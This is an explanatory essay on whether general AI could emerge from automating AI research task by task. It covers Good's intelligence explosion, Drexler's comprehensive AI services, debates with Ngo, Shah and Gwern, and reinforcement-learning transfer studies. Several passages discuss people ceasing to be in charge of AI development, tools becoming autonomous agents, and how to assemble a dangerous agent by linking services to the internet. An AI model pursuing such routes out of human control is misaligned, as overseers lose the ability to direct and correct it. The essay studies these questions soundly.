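# Whether general intelligence could emerge from many task-by-task improvements, and when people would stop being central

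## What does it mean for AI to improve itself one task at a time?

AI research and development (AI R&D) is all the work that produces better AI systems, from choosing questions and writing code to running experiments and judging results. For most of the field's history, people did all of this work. The companies that train the most capable models, including Anthropic and OpenAI, now give a growing share of it to the models. AI might get better at each of these tasks, including building the tools used to improve it, until the whole process could improve anything, including itself, without any single step looking like a breakthrough. Researchers have long supposed that a machine clever enough to design machines would set off a series of ever better designs, but such a machine may not have to come first.

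### The work of building a model

A modern language model is a program with billions of numbers, called parameters, which a computer adjusts by training the model on text. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides the work of producing a model into four activities: coming up with ideas and ranking them, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results, which leads to new ideas.

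In *ZGCM-1*, for example, a Chinese academic group (ZGCM Team, 2026) trained a small model of 7.39 billion parameters from scratch, using AI agents (models that run code and use tools over many steps) throughout. They wanted to know whether a small model could make up for what it cannot memorise by reasoning at length and looking things up. They chose the training data by first testing mixtures of web pages, code, mathematics and scientific papers on a model less than a twentieth of the size. To choose the design, they compared six versions of attention, the mechanism a model uses to relate the words of a text to one another, and kept the fastest because it matched the standard version on training error.

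Then came speed. The team counted four savings: a factor of 1.4 from the new attention design, 1.5 from less precise arithmetic, 1.8 from a different rule for adjusting the parameters, and 1.1 from a change in the network's layout. Multiplied together:

1.4 × 1.5 × 1.8 × 1.1 ≈ 4.2

Together, the four improvements let training reach a given level of error about four times sooner, though none of them is a breakthrough. This estimate is rough because multiplying the four factors assumes that the savings do not overlap, and the smallest factor is based on exploratory runs.

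After training and testing, somebody has to decide what to do next. Nine core members of the team rated the agents as more independent in experimentation, monitoring and deployment than in designing the architecture and learning algorithms. These ratings are the builders' opinions of their own workflow, but evidence from larger laboratories is similar.

AI does best in the middle of the process, after someone has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Favaro and Clark, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025 and that Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. The result depends heavily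 on how inefficient the starting code is, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training.

Keeping a training run going is another such task. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, an engineer gave Claude access to the computers and little else. In about two hours, Claude traced the fault to an obscure debugging setting and confirmed a fix. Anthropic says this would normally take two or three days. This is a company's anecdote about its own product, and only a few months earlier Chan, Padarath and colleagues had found little data on how well AI handles such troubleshooting.

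*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a study from the safety organisation Apollo Research, lists generating and filtering training data among the jobs that companies now give to agents. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) notes that developers also increasingly have AI systems write tests and check code. Anthropic runs an automated reviewer over proposed changes to its code. The company found that reviewing every change this way would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past failures of its chatbot site.

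The first and last steps of the process, choosing the question and deciding what to do next, require research judgement, which researchers often call taste. This means deciding which questions to pursue, which results to believe and when to change course. Chan, Padarath and colleagues cite an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. However, the systems were given both ideas, and choosing between them is much easier than coming up with one.

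Anthropic ran a test closer to researchers' daily work. Its staff collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had chosen better. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview in April 2026 won 64%. But on 127 other moments, where the researcher's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. AI can take over part of this task too, but so far a smaller part.

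### One great machine or many small improvements

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic account of machines improving machines in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

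Good defined the machine as better than everyone at everything, including machine design, so he never had to ask which research tasks it could do and which would still need a person. He also assumed, without arguing for it, that a better designer would always find further improvements worth having. His earlier piece, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), gave something more like a recipe. It described first building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby at many times the expense, and then one with that of a baby Newton for a little more. People would educate this last machine, teach it how it is made, and ask it for a larger and far more economical successor. Good guessed that the date would be 1978.

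In *AIs accelerating AI research*, a 2023 essay for the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra rejects as "too all-or-nothing" a two-phase story common in retellings of Good. In the first phase, people do all the AI research and progress is fairly steady. In the second, a finished superintelligence does all of it, and years of progress shrink to days or weeks. The models of the day could not take over research, but they could write code, suggest experiments and help find bugs. Cotra knew of one researcher who, when ChatGPT went down for six hours, put off coding and did other things until it came back.

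In Cotra's alternative, researchers delegate whatever they usefully can to current models, which makes the next generation somewhat easier to build. That generation can handle harder and more varied tasks, so researchers delegate more and get a larger boost. If this cycle continues without hitting a fundamental obstacle, AI ends up doing all the work. This is Good's end state, perhaps spread over several systems, but much of the acceleration happens before it is reached. Cotra acknowledges in a footnote that calculators and search engines also made researchers faster, but argues that AI models could bring larger and broader gains, which could keep growing with each jump in scale.

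Her evidence in 2023 was a handful of anecdotes. The delegation she described has since happened on a large scale. Anthropic reports that by May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged. She also suggested that each round might bring a bigger boost than the last, but the 80% figure does not show that.

Good divided the process into two phases less sharply than those who retell his argument. He expected the best intellectual feats to come from people and machines in very close, "symbiotic" partnership until an ultraintelligent machine existed. He also remarked in 1962 that if machines communicated closely enough, it would be "a matter of definition whether we had one machine or several". That remark fits the gradual picture, in which a laboratory's whole collection of models, tools and people improves.

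The way AI research usually advances is another reason to take the gradual picture seriously. Favaro and Clark point out that ideas as important as the Transformer, the architecture behind today's leading models, come years apart. In between, people scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and AI is now good at that kind of work. But if progress ultimately depends on rare large ideas, a process that makes only small improvements will run out of improvements to make. Favaro and Clark allow for this, and give a successor to the Transformer as an example of an idea that might then be needed.

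Recursive self-improvement usually refers to a single system improving itself. The Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, defines it as improving one's own ability to make self-improvements. Anthropic uses the phrase for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. A broader term, recursive improvement, also covers gradual, task-by-task progress. It means any improvement whose products are used to make further improvements, whether within one system or across many tools and people.

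In this wide sense, recursive improvement is old and common. Engineers design better computer chips with software that runs on earlier chips, and this has not caused an explosion in chip progress. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by 22 researchers, some of them from OpenAI and Anthropic, uses the same example. It argues that AI may be different because of how much of the work of producing the next generation it would do. The strength of the loop, and whether it lasts, therefore matters far more than whether recursive improvement is found in a laboratory.

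### The claim in four premises

The task-by-task claim, a version of which the engineer K. Eric Drexler has defended, comes apart into four premises.

1. AI can improve each task in AI research.
2. Making improvements is itself a set of such tasks.
3. Gains in those tasks feed into further gains.
4. A process that can improve any task, improvement included, is a self-improving general intelligence.

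AI already helps with some part of every stage, so a weak form of Premise 1 is easy to accept. The strong form, that AI could do the whole of every stage, is much harder to establish, and the main reason to doubt it is AI's weak results on research judgement.

Premise 2 seems almost true by definition, since AI R&D is the work of improving AI. The difficulty is that the tasks change, so automating every task on today's list could leave new ones. For example, as AI takes over writing code and running experiments, people may start checking whether the experiments were the right ones and ran correctly, a job that hardly existed when they ran the experiments themselves.

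Chan, Winter and colleagues describe the loop in premise 3 this way: better AI amounts to a larger and faster research workforce, which then produces better AI. However, a gain in one task can be held up before it improves the next. When Anthropic's engineers began to produce far more code with Claude's help, human review of the code became a new bottleneck, a step that limits the whole process however much the other steps improve. Gains also differ in how much they help later research. Faster training code speeds up every later experiment that uses it, while a neater chart of the results probably speeds up none.

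Premise 4 depends on what "any" and "general intelligence" mean. General intelligence can mean breadth, which is competence at a wide range of existing tasks, or acquisition, which is the ability to become competent at tasks not met before. People often combine the two. *The Unavoidable Problem of Self-Improvement in AI* (Creighton, 2019), for example, describes artificial general intelligence as a broad range of problem-solving capabilities (breadth) that let a system meet challenges its designers never considered (acquisition). A system could have a great deal of one and little of the other. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, mastered chess, Go and Japanese chess, but could not take on whatever new problem it was given.

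Good saw the difference between breadth and acquisition in chess. A machine might beat a grandmaster with a stored opening trap, but he thought that would be a hollow victory. He proposed shuffling the pieces on the back row before each game, which by his count gave 1,440 starting positions, so that memorised openings would be of little use and players would have to understand the game. Storing more openings adds breadth, while learning to play well from a position that nobody prepared for is acquisition on a very small scale.

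It is much easier to get from the four premises to breadth than to acquisition. If AI improves at task after task, it does more things well, which is what breadth means. Acquisition follows only if the improving process also works on tasks that nobody listed in advance. Creighton's article is an interview with Ramana Kumar, then a safety researcher at DeepMind, who thought the route from improvement to general intelligence needed only "a couple of mostly uncontroversial assumptions": that highly competent agents are possible in theory, and that a sequence of local improvements can find them. The second assumption is more open to dispute than Kumar suggested, since a search that accepts only small improvements can get stuck at a design that no small change improves.

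### Whether it is true, and when people stop being central

Whether the claim is true is a separate question from when people would stop being central to AI research. If AI did all the research as well as people could, but the easy gains were gone, people would no longer be central even though AI was improving itself very slowly. All four premises could also hold, so that the process could improve anything, while people remained central because companies or governments required them to choose the direction and approve each new model.

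Automatability means that AI could do the research as well as people at equal cost, whether or not anyone still employs people to do it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "crossover" for a different threshold, the point after which a system's own actions, rather than people's work on it, drive most of its improvement.

"Central" can mean at least three things. People are present if they take part in the work, needed if it would stop or get worse without them, and in charge if their decisions determine what happens. A laboratory director who writes no code may be in charge without being needed for any experiment, while a technician who is needed for every experiment may not be in charge of any.

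Pistillo and colleagues similarly divide the transfer of AI research to machines into doing the work, reviewing it and making decisions. They say companies have handed over most of the work and are quickly handing over the review. Decisions have been handed over least, and people still set the broad direction and make consequential go/no-go decisions, such as whether to release a model.

The three conditions are harder to tell apart in practice. Pistillo and colleagues quote a figure from Anthropic that its Claude sessions are idle about 80% of the time, waiting for a person's input. Those people are needed in the sense that the sessions cannot continue until they answer, but the figure does not show whether the research would be any worse without their answers. Frontier companies have also reported that their teams may accept code changes they do not fully understand, and a person who approves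 work he cannot follow is in charge mainly in a formal sense.

Good wrote in 1965 that after the first ultraintelligent machine, people would never have to invent anything again, so long as the machine was "docile enough" to explain to them how they could control it. This sentence, his best known, separates two of the conditions. People would no longer be needed as inventors, but they might not stay in charge. He found it curious that hardly anyone outside science fiction raised the question of control.

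## Would automating every research task amount to general intelligence?

Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) is the fullest defence of the task-by-task claim. Much of the writing on AI risk had followed Good in imagining one machine that redesigns itself, becoming more capable each time. Drexler argued that AI could reach the same level without such a machine, as a growing collection of separate tools, some of which build the others. In *Comments on CAIS* (2019), the AI researcher Richard Ngo compares this with the work on nanotechnology in which Drexler favours precise manufacturing over tiny machines that copy themselves.

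### Drexler's argument

The core of the report is a short deduction:

1. Advances in AI will let AI take over and speed up all human tasks, bit by bit.
2. The AI R&D tasks that AI does not yet do are human tasks.
3. Therefore, advances in AI will let AI take over and speed up all AI R&D tasks, bit by bit.

By 2017, programs were already doing some of this work by searching for good training settings, better rules for adjusting a model's parameters and better network layouts. People still had to define what each program searched through. Drexler expected that job, along with fundamental innovations, to depend on human insight "for some time to come". But he thought even narrow automation could greatly speed up the testing of people's ideas. He quoted the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's remark that slightly new ideas can have a big impact if they work well together.

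Automating AI research doesn't require a machine that modifies itself. AI R&D consists of loosely connected jobs, such as devising training algorithms, building benchmarks and designing chips, and no single job requires competence at everything. A tool that searches for network layouts can produce a better translator without changing itself. If another tool then produces a better layout-searcher, AI tools have improved AI technology without any program modifying itself. Drexler argues that putting all these jobs inside one agent would make none of them easier, because someone would still have to solve each one. People could still use such a process to build a self-modifying agent, which might be dangerous.

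Drexler also separates two meanings of "intelligent". People call a child intelligent because she learns quickly, and an expert intelligent because of what she can already do. If a drug stopped the expert from forming new memories, she could still solve hard problems in her field. Learning and competence usually go together in people, but a company can train a model, freeze it and release copies that work without learning more. These copies can handle a wide range of tasks, but if they don't learn, any new abilities have to come from somewhere else.

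Drexler holds that general intelligence comes from the process that develops the tools. He calls each tool a service. *AI Services (CAIS)*, an entry on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place, defines a service as an AI system that delivers a bounded result using bounded time and resources. A translator is a service, and so is a system that builds translators. Drexler argues that general intelligence requires an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, and a collection of services gains a capability by building a service that has it. He therefore equates general intelligence with an open-ended service that provides new services. He calls the whole collection comprehensive AI services, or CAIS.

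The collection also needs a way to send each job to the right service. Drexler pictures a space of tasks in which similar tasks lie close together. Each service covers part of this space, like a tile on a floor, and a gap between tiles is a task that no service can do yet. A computer can approximate such a space by describing every task and every service as a list of numbers, or vector. It can then measure how closely a task q matches a service k:

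similarity = (q · k) / (|q| × |k|)

Here q · k means multiplying the matching numbers in the two vectors and adding the results, and |q| and |k| are the vectors' lengths. In a toy space with only two numbers, one for how much a task involves images and one for how much it involves language, a request to sort holiday photographs might be (0.9, 0.1). Its similarity to an image classifier at (1, 0) is about 0.99, and its similarity to a translator at (0, 1) is about 0.11, so the request goes to the classifier.

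This kind of matching works on a large scale. Drexler cites the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, which used it to recommend products across billions of items and customers. However, a search for the nearest service will return one even if it is a poor match, so the system must also recognise when no service is close enough to the task. Drexler would pass such a task to a broader, slower service that trains a new tool for it. He also imagines still broader and more expensive services that do AI research, searching for new designs, training methods and data. He concludes that the whole arrangement would be a general artificial intelligence, with no single agent at its centre.

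### What the argument assumes

The argument depends mostly on its first premise, that AI will take over every human task. If that is true, and AI research consists of human tasks, then AI will take over AI research. But someone who expects AI to stall at research judgement already rejects that premise, and the argument gives them no reason to reconsider.

An AI that could do every human task would have as much breadth as humanity. Learning an unfamiliar job is surely a human task, so the AI could also acquire new skills. The argument therefore assumes generality from the start and cannot show that generality emerges from many small improvements.

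This argument is fair for Drexler's purpose. He introduces the statement with "By hypothesis", and he was writing largely for people who already expected very advanced AI but thought it would come from a self-improving agent. He shows them that AI could take over AI research by the same gradual route as other work, which anyone watching only for a machine that rewrites itself would miss.

If the first statement covers only tasks that have a clear score, such as making training code faster while it still passes its checks, then it follows only that AI can take over the clearly scored parts of AI research. Whether it can take over the rest remains open. "Bit by bit" is also ambiguous. It could mean that AI will eventually do the whole of each task, or only that it will keep doing more of each one. In the second case, every research task could get faster year after year and still need a person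 for some part of it.

The second statement has a smaller flaw. People also cannot do some of the research tasks that AI does not do, such as fully explaining why a large model produced a particular answer. An AI that could do everything people can do might still be unable to do these tasks, and further progress could depend on one of them.

### From "each task" to "any task"

Even if the first statement is true, there is a gap between two claims that sound alike:

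- **Each task:** for every task, there is some AI system that can do it.
- **Any task:** there is one process that, given any task, can build an AI system that does it.

Even if each research task can be automated, it does not follow that one system could do any task, including new ones. Similarly, every lock in a city may have a key even though no locksmith there can cut a key for every lock, let alone for a new kind invented next year.

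Drexler lists separate networks that researchers had built before 2019 for recognising faces, playing Go, translating languages and predicting the properties of molecules. Each new network brought AI a little closer to having a system for each task. But people had chosen the data and design for each one, and it was the research community that could move on to the next task, so the general ability belonged to people.

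One process can sometimes cover a whole class of tasks, including tasks that nobody has met. In a later essay, *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, Drexler gives the example of automatic differentiation. To train a network, a computer has to work out how much the error would change if each parameter changed slightly. Researchers used to derive the formulas by hand for each family of models, until tools such as Theano did it for them. These tools rely on the chain rule from calculus. If one step g feeds into another step f, so that y = f(g(x)), then:

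dy/dx = f′(g(x)) × g′(x)

The rule applies to any number of steps, so the tool also works on future networks that combine known steps in new ways. Nobody has found a comparable rule for research as a whole.

Drexler relies instead on the service that develops services. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (2019), in a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, writes that creating a new service is itself a task, so AI can eventually take it over. When a new task comes along, the collection of services can then create a service for it, by training a new system or combining existing ones. Shah says the collection can therefore perform any task.

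This closes the gap, but only by including the "any task" claim in the list of tasks that AI can do. Translating French into English is a fairly definite task, but "creating a new service" covers an unlimited number of tasks that may have little in common. A system that has created a thousand services could fail at the next one, and assuming that it will succeed means assuming that it has acquisition. Automating every task on a fixed list would therefore amount to general intelligence in the fuller sense only if the list included handling any task not otherwise on it.

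A sensible standard for "any task" would be any task that capable people could learn to do with reasonable effort and expense. Drexler himself points out that limits on time, information and resources rule out competence at literally every task, even for an ideal learning algorithm. For example, no research process could build a tool that predicts the tosses of a fair coin.

In the discussion under Shah's summary, the computer engineer Wei Dai asked how anyone would build a service that forecasts how disruptive a new technology will be. There are few past cases to train it on, and they may be a poor guide to the next one. Dai thought that a narrow tool could easily miss what was new about the technology, while a general reasoner capable of the task could also replace many of the narrow services. Shah replied that he had no detailed design in mind and was extrapolating from AI's past progress,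 which suggested that it would handle increasingly complex tasks. That progress is a good reason to expect AI to handle a wider range of tasks, but a weaker reason to expect a service that can build whatever anyone asks for.

### A request for a new tool

How much acquisition a request requires depends on how new it is. Suppose a laboratory tests ideas for better training on small models, because large models are expensive. It asks for a tool that reads the records of a small experiment and predicts whether the improvement will survive in a large model. The request then passes through roughly the stages that Drexler describes:

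| Step | Routine part | Part that requires acquisition |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Turning the request into a written brief | Deciding what "survive" means, and whether it is worse to waste a large experiment or to miss a good idea |
| Data | Collecting old records and putting them in one format | Noticing which experiments are missing and why that matters |
| Training | Choosing a model, adjusting its settings and running the job | Usually none, unless no existing method works |
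| Testing | Scoring predictions on past experiments that the tool did not see in training | Finding a way to test the tool on ideas unlike past ones |
| Release | Installing the tool, watching for faults and retraining it on new results | Recognising when research has changed so much that the tool no longer works |

A routine process can go wrong at the data step. Suppose the laboratory has run 500 small experiments and repeated 20 of them with a large model, and the improvement survived in 15. A tool trained on those cases might learn that about three quarters of improvements survive. But researchers chose those 20 because they looked promising. Nobody knows how the other 480 would have turned out with a large model, and they include the unusual ideas that the laboratory most needs predictions for. If the test cases come from the same 20, the tool could pass its test and still be useless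 for the other 480.

A developer who has seen the same problem in medical data may spot it immediately, while others must work out that something is wrong and which further experiments would fix it. The hardest thing to supply for a new task is often the evaluator, meaning the test, score or person that decides whether a proposed change is an improvement. Searching for better training settings is routine once a score exists, but someone must first devise a score worth improving.

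Drexler expected people's role to shift from technical implementation to describing tasks and evaluating performance. In this example, people would still do the specification and testing, which include much of the work of acquiring a new ability. A laboratory organised this way might be able to produce a tool for almost any reasonable request. The laboratory as a whole would then have general intelligence, but its AI services might not have it without the people.

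A more familiar request would need less acquisition. If the laboratory already had a tool that made these predictions for changes to training data and wanted one for changes to network layout, an AI service could reuse much of the old specification and many of the tests. Because acquisition comes in degrees, AI might extend it gradually by handling requests less and less like earlier ones. The gap between "each task" and "any task" does not rule out continued progress of this kind, though Drexler's argument does not guarantee it.

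### Why the services might not stay separate

Ngo found part of Drexler's forecast plausible, namely that AI services would replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before any single system could do nearly everything. For example, AI might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace them in most cases, without understanding law as people do. AI could then do a wide range of tasks while having little ability to acquire new skills.

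Ngo doubted that narrow services would combine well, because many complex tasks do not divide neatly. His example was writing his comments on Drexler, which required him to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it as he wrote and draw on a wide range of background knowledge. He could not see how one service would do the understanding and pass it to another that did the writing. He also noted that people use many of the same mental abilities for different tasks. If many services needed similar abilities, merging them would probably be more efficient, and it would be better still if the merged system could learn new tasks quickly without retraining. Such a system would look like the single general system that Drexler thought unnecessary.

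Even if tasks did divide neatly, an overseer would have to decide how to combine the services for a new task, and Ngo thought it would need a broad understanding of the world. This is a serious problem for the idea that generality emerges from narrow parts, because if the parts need a general overseer to handle new tasks, much of the generality comes from the overseer.

Drexler answers that people already divide up work to accomplish what no individual could. A company that makes chemicals employs chemists, engineers and financial managers, and the people who coordinate them need only some of what each specialist knows. He gives a small-scale example from machine translation in 2017, in which one part of a network sent sentence fragments to a few specialists chosen from thousands of small networks. The overseer could likewise consist of narrower services, as Ngo expected Drexler to say. The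 disagreement is then about whether such an arrangement could compete with a more unified system.

The translation example supports Drexler on the value of specialisation, but the small networks developed their specialities during training, inside a single system, without anyone assigning them. That is closer to what Shah expected. He thought collections of services would come first, because people can build them sooner and with less computing power, but he expected integrated systems to overtake them once there was enough data and computing power. In computer vision and language processing, training one system on the whole job, from raw input to final answer, had worked better than dividing the job into parts by hand.

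In an email Shah posted, Drexler replied that a single agent seems more flexible and efficient only because people imagine it as a box and ignore the machinery inside. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks one agent is simpler by definition, but it does not explain away the results Shah had in mind. Shah still agreed that a collection of services could be generally intelligent as a whole, but disputed how long it would remain the best way to organise AI.

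In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the independent writer Gwern Branwen gave another reason to doubt that tools would remain tools. A tool that only gives advice must wait for a person to act, so people can save time and money by letting it act for itself. Gwern also argued that agents can learn better because they can decide which data to collect, which experiments to run and where to use computing power. In the laboratory example, an agent could order large experiments on a few of the 480 neglected ideas, while a tool restricted to the existing records could not. The pressure to use agents may therefore be strongest where a task is new.

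Drexler's scheme can include such agents. He allows for services that plan and act on a set task, but disputes the need for an agent that keeps transforming itself and pursues open-ended goals. He admits, however, that there is "no bright line" between safe services and dangerous agents, and that advanced services would make dangerous agents easier to build. Dai suggested that someone could build one simply by connecting a service that makes plans to one that carries them out, and giving them access to the internet. Companies' current use of agents in AI research fits Gwern's prediction that tools would become agents. It also fits Drexler's scheme to the extent that people still give those agents specific tasks.

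### Broad models before comprehensive services

Drexler published his report a month before OpenAI's first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model. In *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, the researcher Matthew Barnett (2023) still agreed with many parts of the report but thought it had neglected foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many uses. The report gave him the impression that people would train a separate model from scratch for each task in the economy, although he allowed that Drexler may not have meant this. A commenter on Barnett's post thought AI was moving towards one huge, unified system, and that GPT-4 was already more unified than readers of Drexler would have expected.

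In July 2023, Drexler reviewed his report in light of these models. He acknowledged that he had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, whereas a single language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. In 2019 he had written that "Generality is a challenge, not a default". He now argued that generality makes specialisation easier, because developers can adapt a broad model to a particular job with further training or just instructions.

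He also conceded that language models significantly weakened his argument that a unified agent would be more complex to build than a collection of services, although he did not think they refuted it. Language models also led him to think that general agents might be easier to achieve than he had believed. But he still knew of no persuasive argument that a powerful single agent would be more valuable or safer than an equally capable system of task-focused agents. He thought his account still fitted how people used language models in practice, linking different models and tools together.

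*The Reality of Recursive Improvement* gives two explanations of where generality might come from. Drexler first argues that coordinating tools is itself a task, so no individual tool has to be general and generality can be "systemic, emergent". This resembles his earlier argument about the service that develops services, and has the same weakness: coordinating tools for a new purpose may be the task that requires acquisition. He then says that language models now offer a more integrated kind of generality, because they can interpret requests, propose solutions, use tools and judge results. Once automated research can supply focused tools on demand, he thinks it natural to call the whole resource artificial, general and intelligent.

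In the laboratory example, a language model might request a definition of "survive", flag the 20 follow-up experiments as possibly unrepresentative, and suggest others to run. It would then be acting as Ngo's overseer, with the broad understanding he thought that role would need. Much of the system's generality would come from training one model on broad data, and linking tools together would add to it.

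Broad models arrived before anyone had built a comprehensive collection of narrow services, so today's systems cannot show whether those services would have become general on their own. They can provide evidence of how well a broad model with tools performs on requests unlike anything in its training.

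## Does training on many separate tasks produce general ability?

A language model gets most of its breadth from its first round of training, in which it learns to predict the next word across a huge quantity of text. Developers then train it on specific tasks, increasingly ones with answers a computer can check, such as mathematics problems and programming exercises. They use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes several attempts, a program scores them, and training then adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called this the "de facto new major stage" of training, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reposted.

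Training on many separate tasks widens the range of tasks a model can do. Whether it also improves the model's ability to learn new skills depends on how much of the gain carries over to tasks the developers left out of the training.

### One training step

Researchers call a source of such tasks an environment. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) describe 400 environments they built, including one in which a model has to sort a list of numbers. One program generates the lists, so the supply never runs out. Another sorts each list and compares the result with the model's answer. The model can't run code, so it has to sort the list by reasoning in text.

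Suppose the list is 7, 2, 9, 4 and the model attempts it eight times, with some randomness so that the attempts differ. Two attempts end in 2, 4, 7, 9 and receive a reward of 1. The other six go wrong and receive 0. The average reward is 0.25, so each correct attempt did 0.75 better than average and each wrong one did 0.25 worse. The computer then adds up a correction over all eight attempts:

change in parameters = α × Σ (reward − average reward) × ∇ log p(attempt)

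Here p(attempt) is the probability that the model produces that attempt, and ∇ log p(attempt) is the direction of parameter change that raises that probability fastest. The small number α sets the step size. The update makes the two correct attempts, including all the reasoning in them, more likely and the six wrong ones less likely.

Training rewards only the final list, so a training step also reinforces a lucky guess. Over thousands of lists, though, a method that works will earn more reward than guessing.

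If all eight attempts are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the average, so the correction is zero. A model therefore learns only from problems it sometimes solves. Zeng and colleagues deal with this by making the lists longer whenever the model gets at least 90% of the hardest current problems right. In a task such as shopping on a website, an attempt is a series of actions rather than one answer, but the principle is the same.

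### How far the training carries over

Zeng and colleagues note that earlier work on game-playing agents and language models had already found that the variety of training tasks matters, often more than the quantity of data.

Researchers tested whether reinforcement learning on more environments improves performance on unseen ones. They set aside 50 of their 400 environments and trained each of four models separately on 1, 4, 16 and 256 of the rest. All four did better on the unseen 50 as the number of training environments grew. A single environment can generate unlimited problems, so the models trained on only one had plenty of practice problems but little variety.

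They then took a model of 1.5 billion parameters that had stopped improving on a collection of about 136,000 problems. Training it on all 400 environments raised its average score on six benchmarks in mathematics, programming and logic by 3.37 percentage points. Continuing with the old collection added only 0.49 points, despite using more than three times the computing power. Nobody designed the environments to resemble the benchmarks, so the gain is real transfer, but it is modest. The benchmarks, like the environments, also consist largely of self-contained problems with checkable answers.

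Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, chose environments that differ much more. They trained models of 3 billion and 7 billion parameters in one environment at a time and tested them in all five. The results for the larger model, in points out of 100, were:

| Training environment | Gain in that environment | Average change in the other four |
|---|---|---|
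| WebShop (online shopping) | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine) | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft (making items in a game) | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks described in text) | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI (moving around a grid) | +21.8 | −3.2 |

The model gained an average of about 41 points where it had trained and 3.4 points elsewhere across the five rows. The smaller model gained an average of about 51 and 3.3 points, respectively.

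Training carried over best where two environments needed the same skill. After training on SearchQA, the larger model's WebShop score rose from 28.59 to 47.07, because it had learned to write better search queries and pick the useful facts out of long results. Training it on BabyAI instead cut its WebShop score to 10.25. Xi and colleagues attribute the drop to the list of available actions that BabyAI gives at every step, which the model came to rely on. That can't be the whole explanation, since the same training raised the smaller model's WebShop score from 15.30 to 28.36.

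Adding skills one after another worked better. A model trained on WebShop and then on TextCraft scored 82.50 on TextCraft, slightly better than one trained on TextCraft alone, and its WebShop score fell only slightly, from 86.50 to 86.32. Training on all five tasks in sequence worked about as well as mixing them. Developers can so keep adding skills to a model this way without losing much of what it could already do, which supports premise 4 if general intelligence means breadth.

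Other experiments found that gains shrink as tasks become less similar to the training tasks. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), training on some tasks in an area improved results on others in the same area, by 6.3% in arithmetic and 11.7% in algebra. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) reports that gains carried over between mathematics and code, which call for similar reasoning, but not from either to reasoning that requires a lot of knowledge. The choice of environment also matters. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), the important factors were how much information an environment presents and how much planning it demands.

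The models in both of the larger studies had at most 7 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models have. Larger models trained on thousands of environments might transfer more. *Agent-World* (2026) partly tests this possibility by increasing the number of training environments from none to 1,978. The average score on four tests of tool use rose from 18.4% to 38.5%. About half of that increase came from one test of web searching, where the score rose from 7% to 47%. Average scores rose more slowly after the first 500 environments but were still rising at 1,978.

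### Enough tasks, or one skill at a time

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argues that training models task by task shows they lack people's ability to learn on the job. Companies buy environments that teach a model to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel, whereas people don't need a special training phase for every piece of software they might one day use. Patel reasons that if models will soon have this ability, teaching them these skills in advance is pointless, and if they won't, human-level AI is not close.

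Patel illustrates this with a conversation between a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist's work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and that it would be easy to train a model for it. Patel thinks this reply misses why people are valuable. A laboratory would have to train one system for the way it prepares its slides, another for the next small job, and so on, while a person learns each job from a few corrections.

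Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave the opposing view in a February 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He compared reinforcement learning with the early history of language models. He said GPT-1, trained on a narrow range of text (fan fiction, as he remembered it), did not generalise well, but GPT-2 did after training on a broad sample of the web. GPT-2 could continue the pattern in a list of house sizes and prices, in effect performing a crude statistical regression that nobody had taught it. He expects the same to happen as reinforcement learning spreads from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks. On this view, developers need enough variety in training environments for the model to generalise, rather than an environment for every skill.

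This is a good answer to Patel's dilemma, which leaves out the possibility that practising many skills could itself produce a better learner. The experiments on unseen environments also fit Amodei's prediction that transfer grows with variety. But his comparison is weak in one respect, because GPT-2's developers could use the enormous variety of text already on the web, whereas somebody has to build each environment. In *Agent-World*, the benefit of building more was already shrinking.

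The kind of variety in training tasks may matter more than the number of tasks. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) distinguishes adding more problems under fixed rules from building environments with different rules. It attributes agents' frequent collapse under new rules to training on a narrow set of fixed environments. Training on a thousand variants of an online shop, for example, might make a model much better at using shops without doing much to improve its ability to learn.

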